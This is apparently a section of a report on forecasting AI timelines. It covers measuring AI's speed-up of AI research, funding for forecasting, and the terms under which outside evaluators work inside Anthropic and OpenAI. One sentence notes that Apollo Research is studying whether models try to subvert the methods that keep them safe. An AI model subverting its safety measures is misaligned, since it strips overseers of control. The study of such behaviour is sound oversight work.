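Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it stated that it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

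The statement is therefore a forecast, not a second measurement of a doubling, but it is still evidence because Anthropic has seen models and records that outsiders haven't. Cotra thought METR's findings already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR itself found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed it (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

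Part of this dispute is about rounding. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The later AECI figure had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so data of this kind can't show whether the speedup was above or below two. Publishing the estimate and its interval would have been more useful to forecasters than reporting only that it was below two.

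### Separating AI from computing power and staff

Comparing a company's progress before and after it adopted better AI can't isolate AI's contribution if the company also hired people and bought chips. More before-and-after comparisons may not help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and computing power improved together, so estimates may credit software with gains that depended on more computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

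A company could separate the effects of better AI and more computing power by running an experiment on its own projects. It would randomly assign some projects to use its newest AI and others to use a model from a year earlier, then give a randomly chosen half of each group twice the usual computing power. Staff numbers would stay the same. After a few months, an outside evaluator would measure how much each project had reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a private test.

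Suppose that the newest AI doubles researchers' productivity and that Greenblatt's formula is right. Progress in each group, relative to projects with the older AI and the usual computing power, would be:

| | Usual computing power | Twice the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older AI | 1 | 1.37 |
| Newest AI | 1.46 | 2 |

The example also shows why METR and Tadepalli could disagree about AI's share even with perfect data. AI accounts for 46% of the total gain if the newest AI is added first, and 63% if the computing power is added first. Both percentages are correct, because each input makes the other more useful. A forecaster needs the whole table, since it also shows how much progress would slow if a company could no longer get more chips.

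Such an experiment would need about 54 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect, if the logarithm of progress varied between projects with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ideas would spread between projects, which would make AI's effect look smaller. The company would lose some progress by restricting its best tools, and its researchers might resent the restriction as much as METR's developers did. But the company can decide which tools its researchers use on a project, so they would have less chance to drop out or withhold tasks.

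This is the best design for finding the cause of an acceleration, but it may miss AI's effect on company-wide decisions, such as which large training run to start, so researchers also need to track total progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including the number of researchers, how companies divide their computing power between activities, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. Companies already have much of this information.

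In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) request similar data, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in other inputs if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the current gain at 9%, based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which may be too high. A company that measured the gain per point directly could show whether the speed-up is likely to fade or compound, which METR's estimate of the current pace can't show.

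Companies could give these figures confidentially to an evaluator with enough access to check them. The evaluator could then publish growth rates without revealing how the company achieved them. This would protect most of the trade secrets that Anthropic cited as its reason for redacting METR's evidence, and forecasters could still see whether research compute and staff had also grown faster.

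## What funders have paid for, and the dispute over its value

Open Philanthropy, an American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, ran the largest known charitable programme for forecasting. It helped pay for many of the expert panels, tournaments and platforms that produce AI forecasts, then closed its dedicated fund in March 2026. Critics of the programme, some of them highly ranked forecasters, doubt that the money improved many important decisions.

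### Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015 and made forecasting a separate cause area in 2023. Tereick (2024) announced the programme in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*. He ran it with one colleague, and wrote that they were still unsure which kinds of project were most promising and would probably fund several.

By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth over $44 million. According to figures collected by a reader of Tereick's announcement, one grant gave the University of Maryland $8 million for two forecasting platforms to help policymakers. Metaculus received $5.5 million in 2022 and another $3 million later.

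The Forecasting Research Institute received at least $18.3 million, the sum of the grants listed in the table. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's records and from *Forecasting Research Institute*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money.

| What the grant paid for | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting methods, existential risks and early warning signals, for three years from 2025 | $10,080,000 | Open Philanthropy |
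| Forecasting methods and a new platform, for three years | $6,305,675 | Open Philanthropy |
| The expert panel LEAP, for two years | $1,071,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Defining and forecasting "tripwire" tests of AI capabilities | $358,850 | Open Philanthropy |
| The 2023 debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI risk | $150,000 | Good Ventures |
| Defining and forecasting "red-line" tests of advanced AI, for three months | $125,000 | Open Philanthropy |
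| A benchmark for AI forecasters | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| A prize for the report on the 2022 tournament | $75,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The five grants for specific AI projects cost $1.8 million, a tenth of the total. Open Philanthropy counted them as spending on AI risk, not on forecasting. The forecasting programme's total is therefore a poor measure of the funder's spending on AI forecasting, especially as the two largest grants also supported some AI work.

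Useful forecasting projects can be cheap. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a $7,275 contract with Sage, the organization behind AI Digest, to write the questions for its survey on AI progress in 2025.

### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Coefficient Giving judged that the benefits probably outweighed the risk that this money would speed up AI development.

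Applications closed on 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either announcement, so the closure is not good evidence that it thought forecasting had failed. The closure may affect AI forecasting less than forecasting on other subjects, because Coefficient Giving had already funded LEAP from its AI budget.

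### How forecasting compares with measurement

A reader of Marcus Abramovitch's 2026 essay against funding forecasting put the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion that year, so by the reader's figure forecasting received at most 1.6% of the total.

In late 2025 METR asked donors for a similar amount. It sought about $5 million for 2026 for each of its three main programmes, which assess risk across the AI industry, measure capabilities and test automated monitoring of AI systems. The capabilities programme is the most relevant to timelines because it includes time horizons and trials of how AI affects software developers. These figures are fundraising goals and may differ from what METR spent.

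Open Philanthropy also paid for measurement. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in roughly the first ten months of 2024. About $19 million of that (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which is over 40% of what Open Philanthropy spent on forecasting in the decade to mid-2025. However, many evaluations test whether a system is dangerous and may do little to improve forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

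A full comparison would also include spending by Epoch AI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, and the AI companies. Even then, totals would not show which kind of work is better value. With about as much money as LEAP's two-year grant, a funder could instead pay people to attempt thirty tasks for METR, each a month long. The better choice depends on which result is more likely to change a decision.

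### Has forecasting changed decisions?

Abramovitch (2026) argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that charitable funders should stop paying for forecasting. He estimates that funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have spent nearly $100 million on it. After that much spending, he expects to see decisions that forecasts have clearly improved, just as malaria-net charities can point to lives saved, but he finds hardly any. He thinks funding has continued partly because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels productive. Abramovitch was himself the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

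The $100 million figure is rough. It is more than twice the total Open Philanthropy had counted by mid-2025, and it includes money from other funders and investments in companies. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had never received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it, and he accepted the correction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that its work had influenced AI companies' safety policies and informed American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check whether these decisions improved. As a public example, the chief executive cited the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters expected AI systems to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped persuade Open Philanthropy, one of the institute's own funders, to fund better benchmarks.

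Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a stronger claim in the discussion of Tereick's announcement, guessing that forecasts of AI timelines had shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other research. This is plausible, but some of the most influential timelines work consists of long reports and models, such as Cotra's biological anchors, whereas critics like Abramovitch mainly object to tournaments and platforms. Shifting money is also beneficial only if the forecasts were good enough to move it in the right direction.

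Critics also ask why, if forecasts are so useful, companies don't pay more for them. Tereick replied that finance and marketing already rely heavily on statistical forecasts. Better methods for judgement-based forecasts might be underfunded because any company could use them once another had paid to develop them. Another reader suggested that executives may avoid forecasts that could expose their own mistakes. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from organizations that want help with decisions, so there is at least some demand.

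A superforecaster on the staff of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, partly agreed with Abramovitch. The superforecaster knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%, and so saw little reason to fund further gains in precision. Coefficient Giving similarly wrote in its call for proposals that most people would not know how to act on even a rise from 45% to 60% in a candidate's chance of winning an election. But the superforecaster also thought that it was too early to call forecasting a failure, and that much of its value comes from making institutions state their questions, assumptions and disagreements clearly.

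Abramovitch's criticism is strongest for general platforms whose questions nobody has connected to a decision. It is weaker for projects that begin with a particular decision, but funders have tried fewer of these. An economist in the same discussion is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could provide much better evidence than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

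### Would AI safety grants do more good?

Even if forecasting helps, the money might do more good elsewhere. Eli Lifland, the AI Futures forecaster, wrote in 2024 that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He thought work on AI was urgent because, at the time, he gave about a 15% chance that superintelligence would arrive by around 2027. He also thought the Metaculus and University of Maryland platforms had few publicly visible achievements for their cost.

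Lifland didn't oppose all forecasting, and he was most enthusiastic about grants closely related to AI. These included AI forecasting tools, forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with both expertise and a strong record, and questions that would reveal why AI safety researchers disagree. He didn't claim that any of these would meet Open Philanthropy's standard for funding.

Tereick replied that forecasting received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and did not need to become a huge industry to justify that amount. This answers anyone who thinks forecasting dominated the budget, but it doesn't show that the last dollar spent on forecasting did as much good as another dollar spent on AI safety would have.

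Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, thought the comparison was unfair because AI safety had had more time to develop and attract talented people. He also argued that people making very large decisions about AI should invest in checking their own judgement. Lifland replied that forecasting research had a long history too, and that direct safety work would be more urgent if advanced AI arrived early.

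People disagree about the importance of forecasting partly because they define it differently, as Gooen noted after a longer conversation with Lifland. Lifland excluded Epoch AI's work from his criticism, and later learned that Tereick's programme was broader than he had assumed. Someone can therefore oppose subsidies for prediction platforms and still support most of the measurements that AI timeline forecasts depend on.

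Neither side estimated how much good a typical grant does. Without such estimates, the case for preferring AI safety rests mainly on how urgent AI risk is and on how many good safety projects lack money. The comparison also depends on the size of the grant, since a $7,275 contract for survey questions might easily be worthwhile even if a $10 million grant for general research is not.

### Are specialists better than crowds at forecasting AI?

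Lifland thinks many effective altruists trust superforecasters too much. Superforecasters earn their records mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics, while specialists do better on questions that require detailed knowledge, such as the best move in a chess game. He said he did not know whether forecasting AI over many years is more like chess or more like geopolitics.

The 2022 tournament modestly supports his view, since its experts were more accurate than its superforecasters on AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has since said that both kinds of forecaster often underestimate AI progress, and that it would be more useful to identify which individuals to trust, as the institute is trying to do with LEAP.

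Abramovitch would rather ask three smart people than a crowd. The economist who is planning the trial replied that averaging even five forecasts captures much of the benefit of a crowd. In her research on forecasts of social science experiments, averaging reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and other adjustments reduced it to about 16% of the original. Averaging may improve forecasts about AI less because forecasters share more of the same mistakes. But if five people are nearly enough, there is also less reason to keep paying for a platform with thousands of users.

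### Shared money, staff and data

The people who fund, produce and use AI forecasts often work closely together. The Forecasting Research Institute has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving and has done commissioned research to inform that funder's grants. One participant in the debate over Abramovitch's essay wrote that AI companies also pay the institute for forecasts that help them plan safety work.

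These ties are less worrying for forecasts that anyone can later score, because an institute that skewed its probabilities to please a funder would damage its own track record. The funder could have more influence over which questions the institute asks and which results it publishes, and readers could not detect that from its Brier score.

METR takes no payment from the AI companies it evaluates, but it relies on them for access to their models and internal records. It also helps companies write safety policies and has recruited staff from them, including the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. Experience inside a company can make an evaluator better at finding problems, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports. But a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions may be able to limit that evaluator's future access.

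People also move between funders and the organizations they support or study. Ajeya Cotra, for example, moved from Open Philanthropy to METR. These connections don't always lead to favourable conclusions. Javier Prieto worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of Metaculus, but found Metaculus's accuracy on AI unimpressive. When Lifland recommended AI-related grants, he disclosed that he worked with Sage and was doing AI forecasting research himself.

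Funders can have a financial interest in AI too. A funder that owns shares in an AI company might benefit if optimistic forecasts attracted investors. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would, as standard practice, immediately donate any equity from its impact investments in AI companies. This removes one possible conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the companies they study for data and access.

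## How a funder could divide a budget

Critics and defenders of forecasting grants often agree that better measurement of AI would be useful, but a funder still has to choose between projects. A good place to start is RAND's April 2026 list of research it wanted governments, charities and AI companies to support.

### RAND's research agenda

Sarma and colleagues set out five priorities:

1. Outside researchers would rebuild influential timeline models, such as Cotra's biological anchors, and look for the assumptions most likely to break them. Others would build rival models with a different structure.
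2. Forecasters would compete on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and organisers would track which kinds of forecaster do best.
3. Independent organisations would test AI systems continuously and replace their questions faster than companies can tune models for them.
4. Economists would model how AI spreads through the economy, starting with data on who uses current tools and how much more they produce.
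5. AI companies would track how much of their research AI does, in a standard format that they could later share with governments or trusted evaluators.

RAND has a financial interest in the third priority, because Sarma and colleagues list RAND among the organisations that do such testing and need more money.

They also write that investments in forecasting methods and capability measurement "should be priorities regardless of timeline beliefs", but concede that on the shortest timelines most of the agenda "will not matter" because events would overtake it. They still present the full list because they think neglecting forecasting infrastructure would be far worse than building it and not needing it.

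This defence works if AGI arrives late and the infrastructure proves unnecessary, but it is weaker if AGI arrives before the infrastructure is ready, because the funder could have spent the money preparing for AGI.

The table shows how the delay affects the chance that two hypothetical funders can finish acting on a result before AGI arrives. One funder's median date for AGI is three years away and the other's is fifteen. Both think the yearly chance of AGI is constant until it arrives, and both need a year to act on a result.

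| Time until the project produces a result | Median of 3 years | Median of 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 71% | 93% |
| 2 years | 50% | 87% |
| 5 years | 25% | 76% |

RAND's claim is therefore reasonable for projects that finish within months, but not for a five-year programme of economic modelling. Some quick projects are also less useful to a funder who expects long timelines. For example, AI systems may complete half of a set of month-long software tasks by mid-2027, but a funder who expects AGI in 2041 would learn little from the exact date.

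For short timelines, Sarma and colleagues recommend constantly monitoring many indicators, much as quantitative investors follow markets. But they note that AI companies own much of the most informative data on automated AI research, so those companies are best placed to do the monitoring. A funder with short timelines therefore can't get the information it needs most with money alone.

### Comparing the methods

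Seven criteria are useful for comparing projects:

- Closeness to the target: how directly a result bears on the date of AGI or of automated AI research.
- Past accuracy: how well the method's earlier results have held up.
- Time to a result: how soon a funder could use the findings.
- Cost: what similar work has cost.
- Independence: whether researchers can publish an unwelcome result without losing money or access.
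- Resistance to optimisation: how hard it is for a company to improve its result without making its AI more capable in general.
- Other funders: whether somebody else would pay, in which case a grant may only replace their money.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a judgement. The other entries come from reported results, prices and terms, or from simple calculations based on them.

| Method | Closeness to the target | Past accuracy | Time to a result | Cost | Independence | Resistance to optimisation | Other funders |
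| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panels | High: experts give dates | Too cautious on several benchmarks | Weeks per survey† | $1.1 million for two years of LEAP | Medium†: some members work at AI companies | High† | Some† |
| Tournaments | Low†: most questions resolve within a few years | Individuals did not beat trend extrapolation in 2022 | 6–24 months | $8.5 million in two grants to Metaculus | High† | Medium†: many questions use public benchmarks | Yes: American intelligence agencies have paid |
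| Conditional questions | Medium† | Unknown until the questions resolve | 1–3 years† | $150,000 for the 2023 debate on AI risk | High† | Depends on the question | Few† |
| Replication of timeline models | High: the models produce dates | Critics found real errors in the *AI 2027* model | Weeks to months† | $500 to that model's main critic | High† if outsiders do it | High† | Few† |
| Long-task suites | Medium†: mostly software | Exponential growth has continued since 2019 | About a year† | At least $960,000 in pay for 30 month-long tasks | Medium†: evaluators need access to models | High† while tasks stay secret | Some: government institutes and companies |
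| Anchor panels | Low†: they link tests to each other | No record yet | 30–60 weeks for 30 models tested one at a time | About $1 million a year† | High† with open models | Medium†: fixed questions leak | Few† |
| Field trials | Medium† | Showed that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed | Five months of work in METR's first trial | About $74,000 in developers' pay for that trial | High† | High† | Some† |
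| Evaluators inside laboratories | High† for automated AI research | One major estimate, not yet tested | About three months for METR's assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff for that assessment | Low to medium†: the company controls access | Medium†: the company can influence what they see | Yes: Anthropic pays one evaluator |

The estimate for the field trial assumes that METR paid $150 an hour for 246 tasks of two hours each. It excludes the cost of METR's own staff.

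Forecasting methods that produce a date for AGI have the least evidence of accuracy. Long-task suites and field trials are better supported, but somebody must still work out what their results imply about AGI. A funder therefore needs both forecasting and measurement, and probably more measurement, because existing forecasters will use new measurements without being paid to.

The last column can change the ranking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A charity that funds such work may therefore do more to make evaluation independent than to increase the amount of it. Anchor panels, by contrast, might not happen at all without a grant.

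Long-task suites probably deserve funding even though others pay for some of them, because even a rich company can run out of hard tests when it needs them for an important decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied on its February staff survey because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests.

### Two budgets of $20 million

Suppose each of the two funders has $20 million to spend over two years. The budgets below are illustrative and assume these prices. Each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. A suite of 30 month-long tasks costs $3 million, about a third of it to pay the people who attempt them. A trial with 100 week-long tasks costs $1.2 million, half of it for the developers' time.

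| Item | Expects decisive events within 3 years ($ million) | Expects them in 15 years ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-task suites | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Field trials | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Replication of timeline models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anchor panel | 0 | 2.0 |
| Expert panel | 0 | 1.1 |
| Tournaments | 0 | 1.0 |
| Models of economic spread | 0 | 2.5 |
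| Reserve | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Total | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The three-year funder pays for three evaluators at each of three companies. AI's effect on AI research matters most if AGI is near, and METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a small team can estimate that effect within a few months. The fifteen-year funder pays for three evaluators at one company, mainly to develop methods that others can use later.

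The three-year funder also pays for two suites of AI research tasks. The second comes a year after the first and is harder, because AI systems may quickly reach near-maximum scores on the first. The fifteen-year funder pays for one suite of tasks outside software, because people who expect AGI late often doubt that progress in programming is representative of progress in other work. This suite and the three field trials, which would cover several occupations, would test whether that doubt is justified.

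An anchor panel becomes more useful each time researchers replace a test, so it suits a funder who expects many replacements. Over two years, errors in linking test versions matter less than the choice of doubling time. It also takes years to learn whether economic models and scored forecasters are useful. The three-year funder can use the existing forecasts from LEAP, Metaculus and AI systems for free.

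Neither funder changes the amounts for replicating models and writing conditional questions, because this work is cheap and can start immediately. The three-year funder should ask about events in 2027, while the fifteen-year funder can include some questions that won't be answered until 2030.

The reserve pays for follow-up on surprising results, or for preparations if a result changes the funder's plans. It is larger in the three-year budget because companies may refuse access or ask for more evaluators than expected. If each evaluator costs $600,000 a year instead of $400,000, the extra cost of the nine evaluators will take $3.6 million of the reserve. The three-year funder should commit the rest within the first year.

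The two budgets have $11 million in common and differ in how they use the other $9 million. On these assumptions, a fivefold difference in the expected date changes less than half of the spending, which gives RAND's claim some support. But the fraction depends on judgements about each item, and another analyst could easily get a different one.

Both budgets also make sense only if evidence could change what the funder does. A funder certain of AGI within three years should spend the $20 million on preparing for it instead.

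Most people should be less certain than either of these funders. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for a community's combined portfolio than for one person's choices. An uncertain funder could start with the $11 million that both budgets share, then find out which of the remaining items other funders have neglected. Funding each remaining item at the average of the two budgets could leave several projects with too little money to finish.

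### When a few large grants are better

A funder should fund some work on a large scale or not at all, because evidence too weak to change a decision is worth nothing. The experiment on AI research acceleration described earlier needed about 54 projects for an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect. If a funder splits these into three trials of 18, each has only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There is about a 69% chance that one or two of the trials will detect the effect and the rest will not, and the funder may then think that the evidence conflicts.

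Researchers could combine the results of three such trials if the trials used the same design and measurements. A funder who wants that should have the teams agree on both before they start, though this would reduce the variety that separate grants were meant to produce.

Large grants also suit work with high fixed costs. An evaluator inside a company needs a legal agreement, secure equipment and colleagues who can check the work. Sarma and colleagues recommend sustained support for continuous evaluation rather than one-off grants. An organisation can also hire experienced staff more easily if it knows it can pay them next year.

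Small grants are better for finding mistakes. The $500 that the AI Futures Project paid its main critic was probably some of the best-spent money in AI forecasting. If each independent reviewer had a 10% chance of finding a serious error in an influential model, ten reviewers with $50,000 each would together have a 65% chance of finding at least one. A single reviewer with the same $500,000 total would do more thorough work but might share the modellers' blind spots.

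A large grant could go to a smaller organisation. METR's time-horizon programme supplied nearly three-quarters of the quantitative observations in Costa's audit. Paying a group other than METR to write the second suite of tasks would probably cost more and take longer, but it would show whether METR's choice of tasks has misled everyone who relies on its trend.

### Access to AI companies

A grant can pay an evaluator's salary, but the evaluator also needs the AI company to grant access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, during development and internal use. Forecasters face a similar problem, because public models lag behind those companies use for their own research.

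Access can reveal caveats that a company leaves out of its public claims. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but the private version of its August risk report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In October 2026 Anthropic announced broader access for METR. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the British AI Security Institute.

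Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, Anthropic decides whether material falls within a category (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

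These terms improve on the agreement for METR's November review of the August risk report, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But forecasters may still not get what they need most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. Without such data, outsiders can't easily tell whether better AI or more computing power has sped up a company's research.

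OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them safe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the organisation's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

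Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in more detail:

- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
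- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

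The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what forecasters can learn, because those models could show how far a company is ahead of its public products. Transluce and Apollo Research are also studying alignment, not the pace of research. A funder who pays evaluators in order to learn about timelines should therefore ask for specific measurements, such as yearly growth in research computing power and the gain in research speed from each new model. The funder could hold back most of the money until a company agrees to let evaluators publish those figures.

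Some critics doubt that such evaluators can be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A grant can pay for more staff, separate offices and evaluators from outside this community, but it can't give evaluators a legal right to keep their access if a company withdraws it.

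Governments could provide that power. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law guarantees access, a funder should avoid relying on one company's cooperation.

If the evidence is private, researchers also can't see how somebody estimated AI's effect on research, so they can't improve the estimate. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The need for transparency is a reason to keep paying for public tasks and field trials even if inside evaluators produce better estimates.

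### Could better measurement speed up AI?

Better measurement could help developers advance faster, because they find it easier to improve what they can measure. They can also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that are scored automatically, so a good test suite may also be good training material. If an evaluator reports that AI has greatly sped up one company's research, its rivals may try to copy that company.

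One reply is that $20 million is too little to make much difference to developers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading training run costs between $100 million and $1 billion, so a $3 million suite would cost 0.3% to 3% as much. Companies can afford to build such tasks themselves. They also have internal data that outsiders lack, so governments and the public should usually learn more from a published measurement than the measured company does.

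Evaluators can reduce the risk further by keeping their tasks secret and publishing growth rates but not research methods. The information could also help people slow development or prepare for it. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe tracking the automation of AI research as a fairly modest measure that could greatly help people forecast AI progress and perhaps steer it.

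One weakness in the reply about cost is that companies may not have good tests even when they can afford them, as Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey suggests. If outsiders could learn something important from a new test suite that they can't learn from any existing test, developers may learn something new from it too.

Secrecy also has limits, because evaluators often have to run their tasks on a company's own computers, where the company could record the tasks unless an agreement prevents it. Other developers can copy published methods for writing long tasks and timing people on them. Companies also treat some of this information as valuable to competitors, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding it. The withheld material may reveal research methods as well as results, but a funder who accepts that reason for secrecy must also accept that publication can help developers.

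Nobody seems to have estimated how much measurement speeds up AI, so a funder can't show that the benefits outweigh this risk in every case. The risk is probably small for expert panels, conditional questions and replications of timeline models, which give developers little to train on. It is greatest for automatically scored AI research tasks, on which the three-year funder would spend $6 million. That funder could have people, rather than a program, judge some of the work. This would make the tasks less useful for training and more like real research, but each result would take longer and cost more.
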